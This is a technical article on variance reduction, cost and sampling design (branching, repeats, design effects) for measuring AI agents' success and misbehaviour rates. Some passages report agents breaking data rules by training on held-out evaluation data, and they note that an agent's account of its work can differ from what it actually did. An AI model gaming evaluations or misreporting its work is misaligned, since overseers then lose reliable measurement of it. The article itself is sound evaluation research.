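# Variance reduction and cheaper sampling designs for long AI agent runs

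## What is estimated from an agent's runs, and what each run costs

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, and the program executes it and returns the result to the model as new text. To estimate how often an agent succeeds at a task, or how often it cheats or lies about its work, researchers let it attempt the task many times and count. Each attempt often yields a single yes or no. When an attempt takes hours and costs tens of dollars, few studies can afford many, so the estimates have wide error bars. Statisticians faced the same problem long ago in computer simulation, and they addressed it with variance reduction, which means sampling in ways that give a more precise estimate for the same money. Several of these methods also work for agents, though some bias the estimate.

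### A run and its sources of randomness

A run, also called a trajectory, episode or rollout, is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, describes a run as a loop. At round r, the state S<sub>r</sub> consists of the goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model produces an output Y<sub>r</sub> from that state, and the surrounding program parses the output into an action A<sub>r</sub>, such as a shell command. The environment then returns an observation O<sub>r</sub>, and all of this goes into the next state, S<sub>r+1</sub>. The loop ends when the agent calls a "finish" command or, in the definition used in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), when it reaches a step limit.

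A grader then scores the result. The agent's own account of its work is a poor guide to that result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Chance affects a run's result through the model's sampling, the arithmetic underneath it, the environment and the grader. In sampling, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, and a decoder draws the next token at random from those probabilities. One different token can produce a different command, which then affects the rest of the run.

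An agent's runs can differ even at "temperature" 0, where the decoder always picks the most likely token. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the differences between runs to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the model's scores for each token. When two tokens are almost tied, the decoder may then pick the other one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points in single-run scores on a coding benchmark, even at temperature 0.

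The environment also varies. Web pages change, servers time out, and containers run out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Part of that gain was a real change in the probability of success, because above about three times the recommended allowance the agent could use tools too resource-intensive to run under tighter limits. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day. If so, the results of a hundred runs from the same hour are correlated, and they carry less information than a hundred from different days.

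A test script used as a grader normally gives the same verdict on the same files every time, which is why Khanal and colleagues used scripts wherever they could. A language model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same run. It can also be wrong in a consistent direction, which is more serious because averaging does not remove the error. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, and the judge catches 80% of the misbehaviour but also flags 5% of the clean runs. With more runs, the measured rate will settle at 12.5% (8% flagged correctly plus 4.5% flagged wrongly) instead of 10%.

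### The target quantity and the error of an estimate

The target quantity is the number a study is meant to estimate: a success rate, a misbehaviour rate, or a difference between two conditions, such as two versions of a prompt. For a single task, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines it as the probability p that a run succeeds, given a fixed agent configuration and grader. The configuration includes the spending cap. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the cap changes the measured capability.

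The quantity being estimated also depends on the scoring rule. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 command-line tasks. On 30 of the tasks, the average score was 0.221 with all-or-nothing grading and 0.653 with credit for partial progress. Partial credit provides more information per run, but it estimates a different quantity than all-or-nothing grading does.

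The standard against which to judge every cheaper design is a set of independent runs: full runs from the start, each with fresh randomness. The estimate is simply the share of runs with a yes. If the researchers repeated the whole study, they would get a slightly different share. The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average over all such repetitions and the truth. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, takes in both:

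mean squared error = bias² + variance

The misbehaviour rate observed in n independent runs is an unbiased estimate of the true rate p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. With a misbehaviour rate of 10% and 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval is about 4% to 16%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes 400 runs. Rarer behaviour requires more runs. At a true rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will show no cases, and it takes about 1,100 runs to match the relative precision that 100 runs gave at 10%. Differences between conditions are also estimated less precisely than a single rate. With 100 runs in each of two conditions, both near 10%, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points.

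Most studies average over many tasks, and then it matters whether those tasks are the whole subject or a sample from something larger. For M tasks from a larger population and N runs on each, Milletarì and Kundu derive a variance that comes to

τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of p between tasks and E is the average over tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. Take their example of a population in which three quarters of the tasks have p = 0.2 and the rest p = 0.8. Fifty tasks with four runs each give a standard error of 4.6 points, and fifty tasks with unlimited runs would still leave 3.7. No cheaper way of running the agent can touch that remainder, except by freeing money for more tasks. If the fifty tasks are all that the study is about, the first term drops out.

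### Efficiency, and why bias needs a different yardstick

Unbiased designs can be compared by their efficiency, which is variance multiplied by cost, with lower values being better. For n independent runs at c dollars each, the variance is p(1 − p)/n and the cost is nc, so the product is p(1 − p)c at any budget. If a design halves the cost per run but raises the variance per run by half, the product falls by a quarter, and so does the cost of reaching any given standard error.

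The product is misleading when a design is biased, because more runs reduce the variance but not the bias. Suppose stopping runs early cuts their cost to a quarter but misses the fifth of misbehaviour that happens late. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate then settles at 8%. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for equal spending on full and shortened runs.

| Budget, in full runs | Full runs | Shortened runs (four times as many) |
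|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

At the small budget, shortened runs give a smaller error than full runs. Once the budget covers about 180 full runs, full runs do better, because the bias keeps the error of shortened runs from falling below 2 points. In practice, nobody knows the bias beforehand, and measuring it takes some full runs. The bias may cancel in a comparison. If early stopping lowers both conditions' rates by the same 2 points, the difference between them is unchanged. If it lowers each rate by a fifth, the difference also shrinks by a fifth.

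### Where the money goes

Li and colleagues put the average cost of a run at $48, with 262 model calls. A run with GPT-6-astra, the OpenAI model that scored highest, cost $397. The 100 runs needed for a standard error of 3 points would therefore cost about $4,800 for the average model and $39,700 for GPT-6-astra. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take 400 runs and cost four times as much. These figures use list prices with no discount for cached text, so actual bills could be much lower.

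Most of a run's cost comes from re-reading, because the program resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens to the history, step *t* sends about *at* tokens, and a run of *T* steps sends roughly *aT*²/2. A run of 200 steps that each add 2,000 tokens therefore sends about 40 million tokens, close to the 39 million per run that Li and colleagues report for GPT-6-astra.

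Providers charge much less for text that their servers have recently processed and kept in a cache. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Reading 40 million tokens would cost $200 with no caching and about $20 with nearly everything cached. If a quarter of the new tokens, or 100,000, are the model's own output, that output costs $2.50. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on 500 software issues into phases, and cached re-reading was again the largest item in every phase. In the corporate deployment behind *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), 99.3% of the Claude model's input came from the cache, which cut the cost by 88.6%.

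Late steps cost more than early ones because the history keeps growing. In the three-hour runs of Li and colleagues, the first hour took 18% of spending, the second 31% and the third 51%, though cache discounts would narrow these differences. Stopping every run after two hours would have saved about half the money. Restarting from a state saved at the end of the first hour would save 18%, minus any cost of restoring that state.

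Failed runs also tend to cost more than successful ones, since a failing agent often continues until it hits the limit. GPT-6-astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from the security company Irregular, reports the same pattern on a hacking challenge, where the average run cost $40.18 and the average successful run cost $7.15. The efficiency product therefore has to use the average cost over all runs.

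The remaining costs are time on the sandbox (the isolated computer on which the agent works), grading and human review. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents operating a desktop computer can recover from earlier mistakes, itemises all of them. One pass of a commercial agent over 184 tasks cost about $260 in model calls, and having a language model judge that pass cost another $120. The project used 2,050 sandbox-hours and paid ten human annotators $100 each per labelling group to label the failures. The researchers also restarted agents from the middle of failed runs. Replaying the recorded actions needed no model calls, so the continuations of three commercial agents cost only an estimated $533, but judging them cost $2,160. A design that makes runs cheaper does not reduce the cost of grading, which was the larger expense for these continuations.

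The choice of judge can affect the cost of a run as much as the choice of agent. A somewhat older example is *PaperBench*, a benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one attempt at a paper cost $400 in model calls, and that grading that attempt cost $66 with a small judge model or about $830 with a large one.

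Repeats are few because runs are this expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spent about $100,000 on model inference to evaluate seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, with three runs per model and task in its main comparison. Its scores are graded on a scale, but for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 50%, three runs would give a standard error of 29 percentage points.

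### Five families of cheaper design

- Branching starts several continuations from one prefix (the recorded history of a run up to some step, with its environment as it stood then), so that they share the cost of the beginning.
- Common random numbers give two compared conditions the same random draws, so that part of the noise cancels in the difference.
- Truncation stops runs before their natural end, and a variant, which *EarlyEval* (2026) tests on three agent benchmarks, predicts the final outcome from the early steps.
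- Adaptive allocation uses the results so far to send further runs to the tasks or conditions where they will reduce the error most.
- Staged estimation, or splitting, treats a rare outcome as a chain of likelier stages, restarts runs from states that reached each stage, and multiplies the stage probabilities.

These sampling designs may not estimate the same quantity as independent runs. For example, a thousand continuations from a single prefix give a very precise estimate of what the agent does from that prefix, but the agent may behave very differently when it starts from the beginning.

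## Repeated runs: how much results vary and how early they diverge

How much a cheaper design can save depends on how much an agent's results vary and where that variation arises. The largest set of repeated runs comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent tries to fix a reported problem in an open-source program, and automated tests check the fix. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the programs that let a model act) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

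### Scores from identical sweeps

A sweep is one run on each of the 500 tasks, and most researchers report the score of a single sweep. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten identical sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. The standard deviation of a sweep's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, but single sweeps ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a developer could have reported a five-point improvement without changing anything.

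With the temperature set to 0, the standard deviation was at least as large as at the normal temperature in all six pairs of model and scaffold. Ten sweeps measure a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so the increases may be chance. The setting also changed the success rate being measured, which fell from 31.4% to 20.4% for one model. Results were steadier on *ContractBench* (2026), which combines temperature 0 with a simulated clock and fixed random seeds in the environment. Most of its results were identical across three runs, and eight of its 33 tasks produced most of the variation. Three runs are a weak test, however, since a task with a 95% success rate gives three identical results 86% of the time.

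Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many sweeps a comparison needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>) × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of sweeps per agent, σ is the standard deviation of one sweep's score, and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both agents' scores vary.

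| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Nine sweeps for each of two agents take 9,000 runs, and 36 sweeps for each take 36,000. At $48 a run, the average on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 9,000 runs would cost $432,000.

### When runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task token by token and found that the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the run. For one model, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Two runs given the same random draws would therefore soon be applying them to different texts.

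In one example, two runs at temperature 0 attempted the same task, changing how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. Their first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but at token 94 one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then searched inside a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

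Two runs can word their thoughts differently and still issue the same command. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares actions instead of wording, using ten runs on each of 100 tasks with four models. By the second step, runs had diverged on 18.8% of tasks overall, and on 50.5% for the Llama model. Agreement at the second step hardly predicted whether the agent would get the task right, scoring between 0.49 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The outcome may therefore be settled long after two runs first diverge, or it may never have been in doubt.

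### Variation between tasks and within them

On many tasks, the outcome hardly varies between runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and solved all eight on 10, so only 35 tasks had mixed results. If every task had had the same success probability, the total score over 512 runs would have had a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The standard deviation estimated from the variation within tasks was 1.01 points.

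The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between tasks (τ²) and not within them (E[p(1 − p)]):

ρ = τ² / (τ² + E[p(1 − p)])

At ρ = 1, repeated runs of the same task always end the same way, and at ρ = 0, all tasks are equally hard. In the 128-task experiment, variation between runs of the same task made up 34% of the total, so ρ was about 0.66. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.78 for a Claude Sonnet agent on 87 tasks.

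Some tasks also vary much more than others across repeated runs. In the data from *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across repeats, while the tasks that varied had 0.350. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one agent five times on 32 test cases; 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. Because of this unevenness, it is worth giving some tasks more runs than others. Picking tasks by their recorded outcome can be misleading, however, because each record is partly luck. When *Trust Layer* re-ran tasks, scores tended to fall after a recorded success and rise after a recorded failure.

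*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has the most heavily repeated measurements of ρ, with most agents run 64 times per question. The questions came from GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for 16 models that each wrote a program in a single answer rather than working as agents.

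| Source | Material | ρ | Most that repeats can cut the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Contain, Conform, Compare* | 128 coding tasks | 0.66 | 19% |
| *A Trust Layer* | 87 tasks | 0.78 | 12% |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA, by level | 0.30 to 0.77 | 45% to 12% |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | FRAMES, 50 questions | 0.50 to 0.74 | 30% to 14% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99 coding problems, single answers | 0.59 to 0.95 | 23% to 2% |

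The last column applies when estimating the success rate on a wider population of tasks. In that case, a fraction ρ of the single-run variance remains even with unlimited repeats, so repeats can reduce the standard error by at most a fraction 1 − √ρ.

Within-task variance is the figure to use when planning the number of repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of a consistent agent, which can mislead. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.63 and GPT-4o had 0.30. But their figures imply that GPT-5 also had the higher within-task variance, about 0.09 compared with about 0.04. GPT-4o failed almost every task, so its results varied little between tasks or within them.

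Their estimates also fall as the number of runs grows. For GPT-4o, the estimate drops from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. The formula explains at least part of this drop, because it uses the variance of the tasks' average scores, which with two runs per task still includes half the within-task variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) subtracts this within-task part, and a study with few repeats should do the same.

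### New tasks or more repeats

In the earlier formula for a wider population of tasks, τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN), the second term is constant for a fixed total of MN runs, and the first shrinks as the number of tasks M grows. So if suitable tasks are available for free, the most precise plan is to run as many different tasks as possible once each, and to repeat them only when there are no more tasks to add. With τ² five times the within-task variance, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

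Tasks are seldom free, because someone has to write and check them. If a new task costs c<sub>task</sub> and a run costs c<sub>run</sub>, the best number of repeats in the analysis by Zhou and colleagues comes to

N* = √( (c<sub>task</sub> / c<sub>run</sub>) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a new task costs $1,000 and ρ is 0.66, the best design has about three runs per task when a run costs $48, but only about one when a run costs $397, as it does for GPT-6-astra on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. When runs are expensive, it is therefore better to add tasks than to repeat them. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, because ρ cannot be estimated from a single run of each.

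On a fixed benchmark, the first term becomes zero once every task has a run, and from then on doubling the number of runs halves the variance. If the budget does not cover every task, the omitted tasks still add error, so the next run should normally go to a new task.

Treating all MN runs as independent, a common shortcut, gives the wrong error bar for both targets. For a population of tasks, it understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ, the design effect. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but the shortcut gave 2.5. For a fixed benchmark, the shortcut overstates the variance because lasting differences between tasks are included as noise. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, with five runs per problem, the shortcut's intervals were typically about half as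 wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Repeats are worth much more in a comparison. If agents A and B attempt the same M tasks N times each, the variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>)/M + (E[p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)] + E[p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)])/(MN)

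The first term depends only on how much the gap between the two agents varies from task to task, so difficulty that both agents share adds nothing to it. Milletarì and Kundu used the same 104 banking-support tasks to compare a model before and after further training. The success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference was 1.2 points, but it would have been 4.5 with two separate sets of tasks.

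The remaining noise comes mostly from run-to-run variation, at least for similar agents. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that this variation typically contributes more noise than the choice of tasks. In an example on SWE-bench Verified, with two models trained from the same starting point, the error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error due to having one run per task. At that ratio, unlimited runs per task would cut the standard error by more than four fifths.

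The table of required sweeps counts only run-to-run noise, so it applies only to its 500 tasks. For a claim about similar tasks in general, Wang's ratio implies that detecting a 2-point difference would take about 12 sweeps per agent instead of 9, at the median noise level. For a 1-point difference, even unlimited sweeps would barely give an 80% chance of detection.

The first term can be larger when the conditions are less similar. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, ran agents 20 times on each of 54 coding tasks and 20 times on versions whose code looked different but did the same thing. The changes hurt performance mainly on a small set of tasks, so a different choice of tasks could have changed the average considerably.

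Researchers may also want results that generalise across scaffolds and benchmarks, as well as tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks to estimate how reliably the benchmarks rank the underlying models, regardless of scaffold. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1. On any one benchmark, adding unlimited tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10, because most of the uncertainty came from having tried only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The leaderboards contain almost no repeats of the same model, scaffold and task, so the analysis cannot separate run-to-run noise from other sources of variation.

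### Misbehaviour, stronger models and longer runs

Nearly all these figures describe success on coding or question-answering tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) is one of the few papers to count misbehaviour. It gave six pairings of agent and model the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. In 10 of the 312 runs (3.2%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 6%), the agent broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. The rate ranged from 0 of 52 runs for some pairings to 5 of 52 for another, but the intervals for these two results overlap (0% to 7% and 4% to 21%). Because the experiment used only one task, it gives no ρ for misbehaviour, so the coding figures can't be used to decide how many tasks a misbehaviour study needs.

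Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Even without them, a typical pairing's scores varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from one another. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

The noise figures also depend on how often the agent succeeds. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 16% and 64% of their tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a newer pairing that solved 97.8% of its attempts on a sample from a related benchmark. At that success rate, the standard deviation of a 500-task sweep would be at most 0.7 points.

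There is little evidence on long runs. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with length because early differences compound, but they did not test this. Khanal and colleagues included tasks that take a person two hours or more, with three runs each. However, their "variance amplification factor" compares the spread of success rates across long tasks with the spread across short ones, so it measures variation between tasks, not between runs. Even if the paths of long runs differ more, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its probability and peaks at 50%. Longer tasks will therefore give noisier results if they bring an agent's success rate closer to 50%, and steadier results if they push it towards zero. None of these studies repeated runs that lasted a day.

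## The mathematics of branching several runs from one saved state

On a single task, chance can affect an agent's result before the branch point (the step at which the continuations start), after it, or both. Branching reduces only the noise that arises after the branch point, because all the continuations share the same beginning. They also share the cost of that beginning, so whether branching saves money depends on how much of the cost and how much of the noise come before the branch point.

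### Splitting the variance at the branch point

Let Y be the outcome of a run, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let V be the prefix value, the probability of a yes when the agent continues from a given prefix. Averaged over all the prefixes that the agent might produce, V equals the overall rate p. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(V) + E[V(1 − V)] = B + W

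B is the variance of the prefix values, and W is the average variance among continuations of the same prefix. Their sum is fixed for a given p, so moving the branch point only shifts variance between them.

Suppose two agents both succeed half the time. Half of the first agent's prefixes have a value of 0.28 and half have 0.72, so B = 0.05 and W = 0.20. The second agent's runs are nearly decided by the branch point, because half of its prefixes have a value of 0.05 and half have 0.95, which gives B = 0.20 and W = 0.05.

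Now suppose the researcher starts K independent runs, saves one prefix from each, and samples m continuations per prefix. The average outcome for one prefix has variance B + W/m, because the continuations average out only the noise that comes after the branch point. Averaging over K independent prefixes divides this by K:

variance = B/K + W/(Km)

Extra continuations shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited continuations, the variance cannot fall below B/K.

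The estimate has no bias relative to full independent runs if the prefixes come from the agent's ordinary runs, the restored state matches the original, and each continuation gets whatever remained of the step or spending limit. If a run ends before the branch point, its outcome replaces its prefix average. Dropping such runs would bias the estimate, since runs that finish early may succeed more or less often than the others. The original run's ending can count as one of the m continuations, provided it played no part in choosing the branch point.

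### The best number of continuations

If a prefix costs a and a continuation costs b, the design costs K(a + mb). The cost b includes grading, since every continuation needs its own grade, and any expense of restoring the state. Multiplying variance by cost, K cancels:

(B + W/m)(a + mb) = aB + bW + mbB + aW/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

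m* = √( (a/b) × (W/B) )

This is a standard result for two-stage sampling in surveys. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, credit it to William Cochran's 1977 textbook. In their surveys, the first stage is reaching a district and listing its households, which is expensive compared with interviewing one more woman there in the second stage. The formula is also the earlier one for tasks and repeats, with prefixes in place of tasks.

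The table shows variance times cost for the two agents above, with a = $8 and b = $2.

| Continuations per prefix | B = 0.05, W = 0.20 | B = 0.20, W = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent runs) | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 4.95 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 8.13 |

For the first agent, m* = √(4 × 4) = 4, and branching gives the same precision as independent runs for 36% less money. For $1,600, a researcher could buy 160 independent runs, with a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, or 100 prefixes with four continuations each, with a standard error of 3.2 points. For the second agent, m* = √(4 × 0.25) = 1, so independent runs are the best design.

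Nobody knows B and W exactly in advance, but moderate errors in m have little effect. For the first agent, using two or eight continuations instead of four raises the product by only an eighth. Aliaga and Ren found the same tolerance in real surveys. In Ethiopia, interviewing 34 women per district instead of the optimal 15 made the standard error 9% larger. The gain from branching disappears entirely once m reaches the square of m*, which is 16 continuations per prefix for the first agent.

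The formula rarely gives a whole number, so it is worth calculating the product for the whole numbers on either side. If the formula gives less than 1, the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) advise using one continuation per prefix, which means not branching.

### Choosing the branch point

A later branch point makes each continuation cheaper, but it also leaves less of the outcome undecided. Two shares describe the trade-off. Let s be the share of a full run's cost that comes before the branch point, a/(a + b), and let r be the share of the variance that the prefix has already settled, B/(B + W). This r is an intraclass correlation with prefixes as the groups. With the best m, the product for branching divided by the product for independent runs is

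( √(rs) + √((1 − r)(1 − s)) )²

This ratio equals 1 when r = s. Branching can therefore save money only if the prefix accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the variance. The table gives the largest saving for a given precision when the number of continuations must be a whole number.

| Variance settled by the branch point (r) | 20% of cost spent | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
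| 5% | 6% | 28% | 60% | 81% |
| 20% | none | 10% | 36% | 60% |
| 50% | none | none | 10% | 28% |
| 80% | none | none | none | 6% |

Branching later in a run moves you to the right in this table, but also down. Branching works best on tasks with a long, expensive and predictable beginning, such as reading a large codebase, followed by a few steps whose outcome is uncertain.

Long agent runs tend to have the opposite cost pattern. In the three-hour runs described earlier, the first hour accounted for 18% of spending and the first two for 49%, before cache discounts. If 20% of the variance is settled after two hours, branching at that point with two continuations saves 9%. Branching after one hour can save money only if less than 18% of the variance is settled by then. Expensive grading reduces s further because it adds to the cost of every continuation.

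Few measurements of r exist for agents, and most come from training, where developers branch runs to find out which steps deserve credit. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and measured the correlation between the rewards of branched runs. It was 0.385 for runs that shared only the first turn, and 0.464, 0.550 and 0.594 for runs that shared two, three and four turns. If such an agent takes five turns of equal cost, the first turn uses 20% of the money but accounts for 38.5% of the variance, so branching after it with two continuations would cost about 25% more than independent runs for the same precision. Branching after the fourth turn would save about 4%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the training method chose its branch points adaptively and the intervals around the correlations are wide.

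B may also grow as runs get longer. In another search experiment, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, estimated the value of intermediate states by grouping runs that had seen identical search results. They measured the squared distance between each state's value and the value at the start. The average of this squared distance over prefixes is B. It could become large for individual states as they allowed more turns, which they attribute to successful searches making a correct answer much more likely and failed ones making it much less likely.

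Outcomes can still vary a lot after a late branch point. In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) let a model finish its analysis of a maths problem, then sampled four versions of the remaining working and answer. The average variance within a prefix was 38.5% of the maximum possible for a yes-or-no outcome, so W was about 0.096. However, this was a small model answering in one go, not an agent.

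The point where the model is least sure of its next words can be a poor place to branch, even though the program can find it from the token probabilities. *EPIG-Tree* (Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi, 2026) explains that the model may spread its probability over several phrasings that all lead to the same result, while a less uncertain choice between two real alternatives decides the run.

The evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty is a good guide to where to branch. Fu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05 to 0.11) between how improbable the sampled text was and how much the continuations' results later disagreed. In a test on the word game Wordle, however, Khomich and colleagues estimated the values of game states with a mean squared error of 0.57 when they branched by uncertainty, compared with 1.09 when they spread branches evenly and 0.52 when they used their own rule. Their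 rule is meant to improve training, so it does not directly give the best branch point for measuring a success rate. A small pilot that estimates B and W at two or three candidate points is a safer guide.

### Continuations counted as independent runs

A study with 100 prefixes and four continuations each has 400 outcomes, and it is easy to put 400 into the usual formula for the standard error. That ignores the correlation r between continuations of the same prefix. The correction follows from the variance of a sum, as Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, show. If m outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their sum has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². Dividing by mσ², the variance for independent outcomes, gives the same design effect as for repeated runs of a task:

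design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

| | B = 0.05, W = 0.20 | B = 0.20, W = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Design effect with four continuations | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Independent runs that 400 outcomes are worth | 250 | 118 |
| Standard error if counted as independent | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Correct standard error | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| How often a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate | 88% | 71% |

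Branching can be worthwhile even when the design effect is above 1. The 400 outcomes cost $1,600, which would pay for only 160 independent runs, so branching is the better choice if the effective sample size is 250 but not if it is 118.

Some accounts of branching leave out this correction. *R²-Searcher* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, calculates that branching yields about 1.5 times as many complete runs for the same budget, and describes this as a larger effective sample size. The calculation assumes that an average branch starts halfway through a run and so uses half the budget of a full run. One full run and two such branches then use the same budget as two full runs and give three outcomes. But if both branches start from the same point and r is above 0.25, those three outcomes carry less information about the success rate than two independent runs.

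When the number of continuations varies between prefixes, using the average for m understates the design effect. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kalton, Brick and Lê replace the average with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For five prefixes with 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8 continuations, this changes m from 4 to 5.2. At r = 0.2, the design effect rises from 1.6 to 1.84.

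### Many continuations from one prefix

With a single prefix (K = 1), the variance cannot fall below B. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that any number of continuations from one starting point is worth at most 1/r independent runs. At r = 0.2, the limit is five independent runs, and 500 continuations are worth 4.96. At r = 0.8, the limit is 1.25.

A thousand continuations from one prefix measure that prefix's value with a standard error of at most 1.6 points, but that value can be far from the overall rate. For the first agent above, every prefix value lies 22 points from the overall rate of 50%, and for the second agent, 45 points. Data from one prefix can't show how large this gap is, because estimating B takes at least two prefixes.

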